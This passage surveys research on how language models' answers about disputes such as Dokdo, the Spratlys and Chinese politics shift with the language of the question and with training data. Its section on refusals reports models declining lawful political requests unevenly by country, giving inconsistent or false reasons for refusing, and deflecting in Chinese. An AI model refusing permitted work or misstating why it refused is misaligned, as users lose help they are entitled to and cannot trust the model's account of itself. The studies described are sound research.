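Bllossom, one of the smaller models and a Korean one, took Korea's side in 29 of its 36 answers across all four languages to the three narrower kinds of question about Korean disputes. But a model built by the Japanese company Rakuten never took Japan's side on Dokdo, even in Japanese. The study used 16 questions per language, and these models were small even when it came out, so the results are better as examples than as estimates.

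These tests show how much the form of a question can matter. On the comfort women, Meta's Llama 3 gave answers that counted for Japan in all four languages when the question was true-or-false, and for Korea in all four when it had to choose a country. A habit of giving the same answer, "true" or "false", whatever the statement says could produce the true-or-false result. Kim and Kim did not ask those questions in reverse, so they can't separate that habit from a view about the dispute.

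### Do forced choices show what users see?

Few people ask a chatbot whether it agrees or strongly agrees with a sentence. Paul Röttger and colleagues criticised fixed-answer tests in 2024. According to *MillStone* (2025), they found that a model's answers can change when it can answer freely, or when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Other researchers have found that the order of the options and the user's stated identity can also change the result, according to *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026). *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a closed question as a test and answer differently as a result.

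BorderLines shows what a forced choice can leave out. It instructed GPT-4 always to pick a country and to avoid answering "Unknown". Asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 picked Russia and added that other countries do not recognise the annexation. Asked in Ukrainian, it picked Ukraine and added that Russia had annexed the peninsula, which the international community considers illegal. The two answers score as a complete contradiction, although they give the reader much the same facts apart from the country named first.

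Kim and Kim's results suggest that models often take a side only because the test makes them choose. Of the five models' 80 answers to open questions, 59 were neutral, irrelevant or refusals. When the models had to choose between two countries, only 13 of 80 were, so most of the sides they took would not have appeared in their open answers.

Guey and colleagues reply that the criticism applies to unbalanced forced choices. Posing each statement in both directions, with many variations in the surrounding text, cancels out much of the instability. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the scores are unreliable, but the team concedes that it doesn't address the complaint that people use chatbots differently. The method also can't remove a tendency to agree with one side's phrases, because this would look exactly like an opinion.

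Answers to open questions also depend on wording. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on domestic politics in the United States, Britain and Australia, with both multiple-choice and open answers. They swapped loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants", and left the rest of the question unchanged. This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for commercial ones. The models also followed assumptions built into the question, especially in open answers. By analogy, a question about the "West Philippine Sea" might get a different answer from one about the "South China Sea", even in the same language and with no list of options.

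Forced choices are a good way to find the direction of a slant and to compare models, but a poor guide to how strong the slant will look in conversation. They are more realistic for tasks that also require a single answer. If a company has a model fill in the "country" column of a database, for example, the model has to write one name for the Spratlys, and nobody will see any caveats.

### What could cause a language shift

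Guey and colleagues think the training text probably caused the Mandarin shift, since models from every country shifted, but they describe their result as an association and not a proven cause. They recorded only the models' inputs and outputs, so their test doesn't measure Chinese propaganda in the training data.

Even if training text is the cause, that text comes from many kinds of sources. A model's Chinese text includes official articles and the many websites that copy them, but also forum posts, encyclopedia pages, textbooks and some journal articles. All of these could lean the same way, and the lean might reflect what many Chinese people believe as well as what the government publishes. Chupilkin's correlation with public opinion is ambiguous in the same way. Russian propaganda spreading into many languages could explain it, but so could models picking up the views of the people who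 write in each language.

The shift could also come from post-training, which can differ by language. Or a model may infer something about the user from the language and tailor its answer to them, as it might if the user said they were Chinese.

Translation could also affect the answers. Guey and colleagues had people settle disagreements between translations, but small differences remain. The English statement on Xinjiang refers to "genuine human rights concerns", while the Mandarin one omits "genuine". The Mandarin for intruding on China's domestic affairs is also very close to a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. If that phrase appears thousands of times in the training text, usually as a complaint about the United States, it could affect the answer by itself.

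Adding Chinese scholarship to a corpus could make the shift larger or smaller, because that scholarship includes both official arguments and neglected evidence. A score of −0.84 is compatible with either outcome.

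## Comparisons of free-text answers across languages

When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it replied that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'", as ABC News reported in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). Free-text answers like these are closer to what users see than multiple-choice answers are, but someone has to read them and judge which side each one favors. None of the researchers below tested what models had learned from scholarship, and few of their questions were about territory, so most of the results apply to gaps in non-English scholarship only by analogy.

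### Which answer is kinder to China's government?

After finding Chinese official text in training corpora, Waight and colleagues tested whether it affected models' answers. They wrote questions about political leaders, institutions and systems, and put each one to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They then translated each answer into the other language, so that a rater saw both answers in the same language and couldn't easily tell which had been translated. Nine research assistants chose the answer that was more favorable to its subject.

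On 70 questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was chosen as the more favorable one 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, it was chosen 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. So GPT-3.5 wasn't just writing more favorably in Chinese about everything.

The 75.3% figure measures how often the Chinese answer won. It doesn't measure the size of each win or which answer was more accurate. A win from a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a win from a flat denial that China is an autocracy.

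To cover more models and countries, the team had a model judge answers to 828 questions about six countries. The judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. For Russia and North Korea, the judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model.

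Researchers' questions can be artificial, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every prompt and question mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All the models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

The team also examined the political requests that Chinese-language users make to ChatGPT. Half were for new text, such as school essays and work documents, 30% were for information or opinions, and 18.4% were for editing, translation or summaries. A model that writes a glowing school essay about the Party may be following the conventions of such essays, but the pupil still gets a favorable account of the Party.

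### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes this difference, other governments that control their press should benefit too. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, with about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. They chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. This excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, where no single government controls most of what people write.

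In countries where the press was less free, as measured by Reporters Without Borders, the four models (two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic) gave more favourable answers about the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or slightly harsher in the national language.

Models also tend to be worse at the languages of less free countries, such as Turkmen, but there is good evidence that this does not explain the result. A model with a poor grasp of Turkmen might write short, bland answers that seem more favorable to the government than detailed criticism in English, but its Turkmen answers about other governments should then seem more favorable too. The team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages and did not find the same pattern. The result also held when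 the team compared the national languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

Vietnam is the only Spratly claimant among the 37 countries. The questions were about its leaders and institutions, so a more favorable answer in Vietnamese doesn't necessarily mean more support for its claim to the islands.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it publishes a lot on a subject, repeats its main ideas in similar words, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. A foreign ministry in Hanoi meets the first two conditions much better than a history faculty does, because historians publish less and journals expect each article to contain something new. Even if both put all their work online, the ministry would probably influence a model more.

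### Results for newer models

The researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on newer models and posted the results on the project's website.

The site's *Model Audit* covers nine models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and one from Google. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The pattern across countries also persisted with GPT-5.5, whose answers in the national language still favoured those in power more where the media were less open.

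DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59 for China, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference between languages, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan.

To compare models with each other, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a method that also produces rankings of chess players. Each combination of model and language gets a strength *s*, and the probability that the answer from *i* is kinder than the answer from *j* is

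P(i beats j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The *Cross-Model Audit* puts all the models and languages on one such scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. It would therefore win about 98% (40 ÷ 41) of comparisons against an average model.

There is also a little evidence about the Spratlys. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked five Chinese models about China's alleged seizure of Sandy Cay, a reef there. All five echoed the official Chinese view, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models*. NewsGuard also put two of its ten test claims to ten Western models, and nearly all of them contradicted both. But NewsGuard chose claims it already considered false, so the test doesn't show how models describe the dispute in general.

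### Who gets credit for disputed inventions

Many Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 such disputes in 12 languages. The questions were either open ("Who invented X?") or named two rivals ("Who invented X, A or B?"). Two of the 11 models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then recorded which claimants each of the 75,896 answers named, but neither model coded its own answers.

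Most answers acknowledged a dispute, and only 4.6% presented one claimant as settled fact without naming a rival. But the language affected which claimants the answers named. In Russian, 85% of answers about radio named Popov, compared with 48% in the other languages.

A claimant might appear more often in the models' answers because more has been written about them worldwide, or because their own country celebrates them. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave each claimant two scores. The first counts up to eight kinds of national commemoration, such as a holiday, a banknote, a statue or a place in the school curriculum. The second ranks the claimant's "power" within the dispute as low, comparable or high, based on how dominant their language and the writing about them are. The researchers assigned these ranks from historical and bibliographic records, without using the models'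 answers.

| Claimant | Language | Commemoration | Power | Named in that language | Named in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 8 | Comparable | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 5 | Low | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 6 | Low | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 0 | Low | 71% | 59% |
| Bürgi (logarithms) | German | 0 | Low | 98% | 88% |
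| Wright (airplane) | English | 8 | High | 99% | 98% |

They then estimated how each factor changes the odds that an answer names a claimant, holding the others constant. Leaving out the controls for answer length and type of question, the model looks roughly like this:

log odds of being named = a + b·L + c·C + d·P + e·(L × C) + f·(L × P)

L is 1 if the question is in the claimant's language and 0 otherwise, C is commemoration, and P is power. The last two terms allow the effect of language to depend on commemoration and power.

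Asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds that an answer named the claimant by 1.80, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Each extra kind of commemoration multiplied the language effect by 1.11, making it about 2.3 times as large for a claimant with all eight kinds as for one with none. The language effect was weaker for powerful claimants, partly because a name that already appears in 98% of answers can hardly appear more often.

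In questions that offered two names, power was a better predictor than commemoration of whether the answer mentioned a claimant, with rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.25 respectively. Among low-power claimants alone, however, the correlation with commemoration was 0.80. National commemoration seems to matter most for people the rest of the world writes little about.

But it isn't the whole explanation, since Choe and Bürgi gained about ten points each in their own languages with no recorded commemoration at all. Guey and colleagues therefore tested whether the amount of text about a claimant could explain the effect, using the length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. Adding article length to the model lowered the language effect only from 1.59 to 1.50. (The starting figure differs from 1.80 because this was a separate version of the model.)

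The team acknowledges that Wikipedia is a poor stand-in for everything written in a language. Commemoration also produces text, such as news reports about a holiday, so the study only partly separates the effects of commemoration from those of written text. It also can't show whether German scholarship on Bürgi has any effect, because it doesn't separate that scholarship from museum websites, textbooks and other German text.

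The study is still encouraging for the imaginary historian in Hanoi because, by analogy, a model might mention an argument that is common in Vietnamese writing when asked in Vietnamese, even if it usually leaves the argument out in English. Naming the rival in the question also helped, cutting the share of answers with only one claimant from 11.2% to 3.1%. However, people can't mention an argument in their question if they have never heard of it.

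### The same war with the countries swapped

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) kept the language fixed and changed the countries. It used 61 imaginary scenarios, three of them maritime, in which one country's armed forces commit a war crime, an act of aggression or some other violation of international law against a second country. Each is set in a place with an invented name, such as "Eastville", and is paired with a version that only swaps the two countries. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

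A judge model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of inequality: loaded wording, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, choice of legal standards and assignment of blame. The total runs from 0 to 15. Because two long answers always differ somewhat, the team also tested fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. The result of interest is then

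country effect = average score for rivals − average score for control pairs

All seven models, from American, European and Chinese developers, treated real rivals less equally than the control pairs. The difference ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for the smaller of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and was largest in wording. China and Taiwan had the highest average score, 5.33, just above Russia and Ukraine.

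Much of the total score comes from ordinary inconsistency. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, scored 4.53 on the rivals but also 3.75 on the control pairs. Even rewording the opening sentence without changing the countries produced substantial differences.

The swapped scenarios may not always be legally equivalent either. The crime of aggression applies between states, and governments disagree about whether Taiwan is a state. Abboud and colleagues repeated the analysis without pairs in which a party's statehood is contested and reached the same conclusion.

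Some of the unequal treatment came from not answering the question for one country. In 22.3% of the rival pairs, the smaller Qwen rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions, which is consistent but doesn't help someone who wants to understand the law.

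*Poli-Bias* tested only English, so it can't show whether the language of a question affects the answer. But it does show that a model can treat one country less fairly than another without endorsing either one's claim.

### Refusal and slant

How researchers treat refusals can change how slanted a model appears. In the original tests by Waight and colleagues, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost to a substantive one. The reruns dropped any question that a model refused in either language. In the *Cross-National Audit*, that removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek refuses the most sensitive questions, those left for comparison are less sensitive than the full set.

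For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of these requests for five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, including China and Thailand, and 14% for five places that don't. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Xi Jinping or Thailand's king.

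The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote a flyer against Trump without mentioning that policy. Gemini cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

When the board asked for opinions instead, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. But they often cited danger or legal risk rather than approval of the government, so scoring those answers as support for the government would be a mistake.

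All the questions were in English, and the board could not determine why the models refused. Missing scholarship is an unlikely cause, because writing a rude limerick requires little scholarship.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, which found that Chinese-developed models refuse politically sensitive requests more often than other models do, especially on subjects that are sensitive in China. Liu and colleagues point out that a high refusal rate could also come from general caution. They compared how four Chinese and four American models responded to political and non-political harmful requests. The Chinese models' excess refusal rate was 18.4 percentage points higher for political requests than for non-political ones, but this difference vanished when the team left out two of the American models. With only eight models,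 the average is weak evidence.

Their better test used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names. In English, the models refused at these rates:

| Developer's country | Activity in China | In a foreign democracy | In a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain this pattern, because the requests were otherwise the same. The Chinese models also refused requests that involved organising people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%), even when the activity supported the government. Researchers have found a similar priority in Chinese internet censorship. The test can't show whether regulation, post-training or the training corpus produced these patterns, and the American models showed weaker versions of both.

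In Chinese, the models often avoided a request without refusing it. They sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between activity in China and abroad was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting only refusals could therefore make the models seem much more open about China in Chinese than they are. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary, but the difference between the languages is too large for small corrections to remove.

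Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the same requests instead of helping with them, three of the four classified every item. Those three correctly identified 95.2% of the political criticism that involved no organising. A model can classify a request correctly and still refuse it, so a refusal to discuss a dispute is poor evidence of a gap in the training text.

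### How reliable are model judges?

Nobody wants to read 75,896 answers about inventors, so most of these researchers used models to do it. A common measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters a lot when one answer is rare. In the inventions study, the two judge models agreed 97.0% of the time on whether an answer presented a single claimant as settled fact. But both labeled nearly every answer "no", so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 92.5%. Kappa is therefore only (0.970 − 0.925) ÷ 0.075 = 0.60.

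| Study | What the judge had to decide | Compared with | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guey and colleagues | Does the answer name this claimant? | A second model | 0.95 |
| Guey and colleagues | Is one claimant presented as settled fact? | A second model | 0.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Does the answer refuse? | People, on 480 answers | 0.94 |
| Abboud and colleagues | How unequal are these two answers? | People, on 50 pairs | 0.50 |

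Models are thus very good at spotting a name or a refusal and noticeably worse at judging tone and fairness. The figure of 0.50 somewhat understates agreement, because half of those pairs were deliberately difficult. On the randomly chosen half, kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two people.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. *Poli-Bias* used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 as a second. GLM scored the models 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude did, while Claude's own scores for the best and worst of the seven models differed by 2.09 points. A single *Poli-Bias* score therefore means little, but the two judges ranked the models in almost the same order.

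A model acting as judge may prefer answers from its own model family. This is less of a problem in the tests by Waight and colleagues because both answers in a pair come from the same model. The judge might also rate translated text as less warm, so the team showed it each pair once in each language, which should mostly cancel out that bias. When the team used human ratings to correct the model's judgements, the estimates hardly changed.

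Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. A judge trained on the same official text as the model it is judging might treat an official phrase as neutral, and agreement between two such judges would not reveal the problem. When Abboud and colleagues hid the country names from their judges, Claude's scores changed little, which suggests that the names didn't sway it much. Loaded phrases remained, though, and only people who know the dispute well can check for those. Guey and colleagues have not yet had people check the coding in their inventions study, and they call doing so the most important next step.

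### Are models repeating what speakers believe?

As with the forced choices, the more favourable answers in Chinese could reflect what people who write in Chinese believe, and not only what the state publishes. Waight and colleagues recognise this problem, and their comparison of 37 countries helps address it. If ordinary patriotism were the cause, models should also favour Denmark's government when answering in Danish and Finland's when answering in Finnish, but they generally don't show this pattern for countries with a free press.

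But the comparison is inconclusive. People in countries with a free press may be more critical of their governments, and some governments that control the press may be genuinely popular. The two explanations also overlap, because state media can change what people sincerely believe, while censorship and fear keep criticism out of what they write. Chinese text online is therefore an unreliable sample of Chinese opinion, even if the state wrote none of it.

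The more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea fit either explanation, since the Chinese government and Chinese internet users may both be friendlier to those countries than English-language writers are. The results for Choe and Bürgi suggest that ordinary writing in a language can affect a model's answers without any official campaign.

Some would argue that a model isn't at fault for reproducing the views of a language's speakers. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user "may be well served by hearing about Popov", but they worry that users get different histories without being told that the answer depends on the language. This position seems right for inventions, where a model can easily mention both claimants. It is less reassuring when the question has a factual answer, such as what the 2016 tribunal decided.

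What most speakers of a language believe is distinct from what scholars writing in that language have found. Millions of people may repeat the same view of the Spratlys online, while a historian's evidence against part of it appears in one journal. A model could represent Vietnamese public opinion perfectly and still omit the historian's work.

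## Experiments that change the training data or the instructions

Comparing a model's answers across languages can't show whether they differ because of official text, ordinary people's writing or post-training. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), which compared answers in English and Turkish, acknowledges that its design can't even separate the effect of a language from the effect of the text written in it.

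An experiment can separate these causes. Researchers train two copies of a model that differ in one respect, ask both the same questions, and attribute any difference in the answers beyond chance to it. Training large models from scratch costs too much for most universities, so researchers usually take a finished model and train it further on chosen documents, a method called continued pretraining. The main experiment of this kind used news and web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about scholarship.

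### Training a model on Chinese state news

Waight and colleagues, who had already found Chinese official text in a training corpus, used continued pretraining to test whether such text can change a model's answers. They chose Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, partly because its original training included very little Chinese and therefore hardly any Chinese state media. They trained separate copies on three collections of Chinese text:

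- scripted news, which central authorities told newspapers to print
- unscripted news from the same state-controlled press
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, leaving out any that overlapped noticeably with official text

The team paired each of 41,517 scripted articles with an unscripted one of similar length from the same year and on the same topic. The topics were very broad, such as "local politics", so two paired articles could describe quite different events. The team matched the web pages only on length.

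The team trained each copy for 1,000 steps, with 64 passages of up to 512 tokens per step, and saved a version every 100 steps. The first saved version had been trained on 6,400 passages, or at most 3.3 million tokens, which is less than a millionth of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Every version then received the same brief post-training on 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. The team asked 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer from the further-trained version or the one from the original Llama 2, with the same post-training, reflected more positively on China. If the further-trained version's answer was rated more positive 50% of the time, that would mean no change.

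After further training on 6,400 passages of scripted news, the model gave the kinder answer almost 80% of the time. Training on any of the three collections, even the ordinary web pages, made kinder answers more common, so some of the effect seems to come from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the largest effect, and the gap between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that state scripting itself matters.

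The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on unscripted news described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country". But individual answers can be misleading. When asked whether local elections are fair, the model trained on unscripted state news listed several problems, while the one trained on web pages answered that they are fair and that China has a multi-party system.

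The change was smaller when the team asked in English, and much smaller for questions about other countries. The team also tested six more languages and found that scripted news had the strongest effect in traditional Chinese, then Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. This order matches how many tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese of the training text. The effect was weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which share few. So Chinese official text might affect a chatbot's answers about Beijing more in Japanese than in Vietnamese.

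The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and reached the same conclusions. But the effect weakened when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. Companies that sell chatbots worldwide presumably do a lot of post-training in Chinese, so the effect may be weaker in their products.

Commercial training also differs in other ways. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last, and models tend to retain recent text better. The news also came all at once, whereas official articles in a commercial corpus are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Llama 2 started with little Chinese text, so it had little else in that language to outweigh the new material. To save money, the team trained only a small set of added parameters. The reported margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so it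 is unknown how much a second run would differ.

Waight and colleagues seem right to say they have demonstrated a plausible mechanism. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but we can't use the 80% figure to estimate the size of the shift in GPT or Claude. The experiment also doesn't show that journal articles, which repeat one another much less, would have a similar effect.

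### Comparing models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked at the other stage of training. They compared the pretrained and finished chat versions of seven open-weight models, four Chinese, two American and one French. They described imaginary incidents between two real countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked in separate questions which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually flipped between the two questions, as it should if the model favors one country.

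The score for China is

log P(China) − log P(other country)

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 after it, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. It moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and the fourth, Yi, slightly away, but only Qwen clearly favoured China afterwards. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

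There is strong evidence that post-training either created Qwen's preference or brought it out. The evidence for the general claim is weaker, because pretrained models are bad at answering questions. Mistral's pretrained model gave only 0.04% of its probability to the two permitted answers. A neutral score might therefore mean that the question failed to elicit a preference, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. They also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other topics on which they would expect the strongest preferences from Chinese developers.

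Their own figures are weak evidence that pretraining matters too. All seven pretrained models favoured China more when asked in Chinese, by an average of 0.32. Post-training can't explain that shift, except perhaps in GLM, whose "pretrained" version may already have learned from instructions. The finished models shifted by an average of 0.52, which is not reliably different from 0.32. However, the translations could have caused these shifts, because Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

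The two experiments are compatible. Waight and colleagues changed the answers by altering the pretraining text, while Bladon and Bent changed them without altering it. So even if adding scholarship changed a pretrained model, post-training could hide the change.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers would ideally take one answer about the Spratlys and find the documents it came from. One family of methods, influence functions, estimates how a model's output would change if a given document had been missing from training:

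influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the direction in which training on a text would move the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the model's error changes around their current values. Roughly, a document gets a high score if training on it makes the model more likely to give the answer.

These scores are hard to trust. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on pretraining data did not verify that high-scoring documents contributed to the behaviour being studied. It proposes training one model with a set of documents and another without them to confirm what the documents taught. Published tests also conflict, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), with an ordinary search for matching words beating these methods on some benchmarks and losing to them on others. A historian's article that scored highly for an answer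 about Itu Aba would therefore be a lead worth checking with a pair of models.

The nearest thing to tracing for political answers compares whole corpora and not single documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open model families whose training data is public: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used other models to pick out the political ones. For eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they then calculated

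stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. They measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement came in 72 versions, and the models answered each version 30 times.

The average correlation between the models' stances and those in their training data was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the pretrained Olmo 3 and its main corpus. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

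These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that models get their political leanings from their corpora, because each has only eight data points, one per issue. The bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would match a corpus it had never seen nearly as well as its own. The evidence would be more convincing if each model matched its own corpus best. Ceron and colleagues say clearly that they found an association and have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

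Ceron and colleagues also found that the pretrained Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished version, whereas most of Bladon and Bent's pretrained models were close to neutral. Neither result is about scholarship, and the difference between them may come from the topics. Ceron and colleagues asked mostly about domestic policy, and text on welfare or migration may lean more consistently than text on which of two countries had the right to shoot down a plane.

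### Asking a model to be neutral

The cheapest correction is to tell the model not to be biased. In their test on 109 historical events, Salnikov and colleagues added one line to the question: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes." They also tried naming the country behind each viewpoint, and then swapping those names so that the American account carried China's name and the other way round. For the 14 events involving the United States and China, the results were:

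| Model | American view: original question | American view: neutrality line added | American view: countries named | "Both incorrect": countries named | "Both incorrect": names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 83% | 71% | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31% | 36% | 24% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 38% | 26% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 67% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

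Each model answered 42 times, so the instruction to be unbiased changed the number of American choices by only one or two. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view slightly more often with the instruction. But when Salnikov and colleagues told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models chose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time, so they could follow instructions about viewpoint. The word "unbiased" doesn't specify what a model should change if it already treats the American account as unbiased.

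Simply naming the countries had a far bigger effect on GigaChat, a Russian model. It chose the American account 14% of the time, down from 71%, and mostly called the two accounts equally correct instead.

The results with swapped names are harder to interpret. Swapping the names should leave a model's choice unchanged if it depends only on the arguments, and reverse it if it depends only on the names. Three of the four models instead called both accounts incorrect much more often. That is sensible, since an American defence of sanctions on China isn't China's position, even when it carries China's name. The swap shows that the names affected the models' answers, but it's a poor measure of favouritism.

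A neutrality instruction had a larger effect in Bladon and Bent's test. They told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". On the question of who had acted more justifiably, China's score fell from +3.09 to +1.37. That lowered the odds from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is still far from neutral. On the reverse question, the preference shrank by only 36%.

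The researchers also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. France's Mistral most favoured Bretherland. Neither model's training data can have included any history of these places, so more scholarship about real disputes wouldn't necessarily remove this kind of preference.

### Filtering out Russian propaganda

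A developer can instead remove the text it distrusts. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that the company did so because Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with propaganda, and because other researchers have found the resulting falsehoods in language models' output.

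The team first blocked websites on lists of propaganda outlets, including those banned by Latvia's media regulator, but still found a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text. They then used a program that groups documents by which words tend to occur together to divide the Russian text into 200 clusters, and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

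The second step addresses a real problem, since a list of banned websites would have missed most of the official Chinese text in CulturaX. If the same is true of Russian, Tilde had to check the content of each text as well as the website it came from.

But the clusters group texts by subject rather than viewpoint. A Russian historian whose archival research contradicts the Kremlin's account of 1939 uses much the same vocabulary as the Kremlin, so a filter like this would probably delete both. Bergmanis and colleagues describe the topic filter only for Russian. Even if the aim was only to remove lies, this selects a viewpoint, because the model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish, Latvian and English text but loses most of what Russians wrote about it, including those who opposed it.

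Leaving everything in would also favour the viewpoint of whoever publishes most. A narrower filter might delete only passages copied from known official texts, as Waight and colleagues did when they prepared their ordinary web pages. That would keep more of the independent historians' work, but it would also let through propaganda in new wording.

The published benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so they don't measure how the filter affected the model's answers about Ukraine. To find out, Tilde would have needed to train a second model without the filter, which is a lot to ask when the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

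### Training for the same answer in every language

If a model tells Chinese and English speakers different things, one could train it to be consistent. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* and report significant improvements across 26 languages. They measured whether translations of the same question get matching answers, which doesn't establish how the training affects answers about international disputes.

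Making a model's answers consistent across languages also requires choosing which answer the others should match. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) uses the majority answer. The method asks a model the same cultural question in eight languages, then trains it to prefer the answer it gave in most of them over any different answers it gave in the rest.

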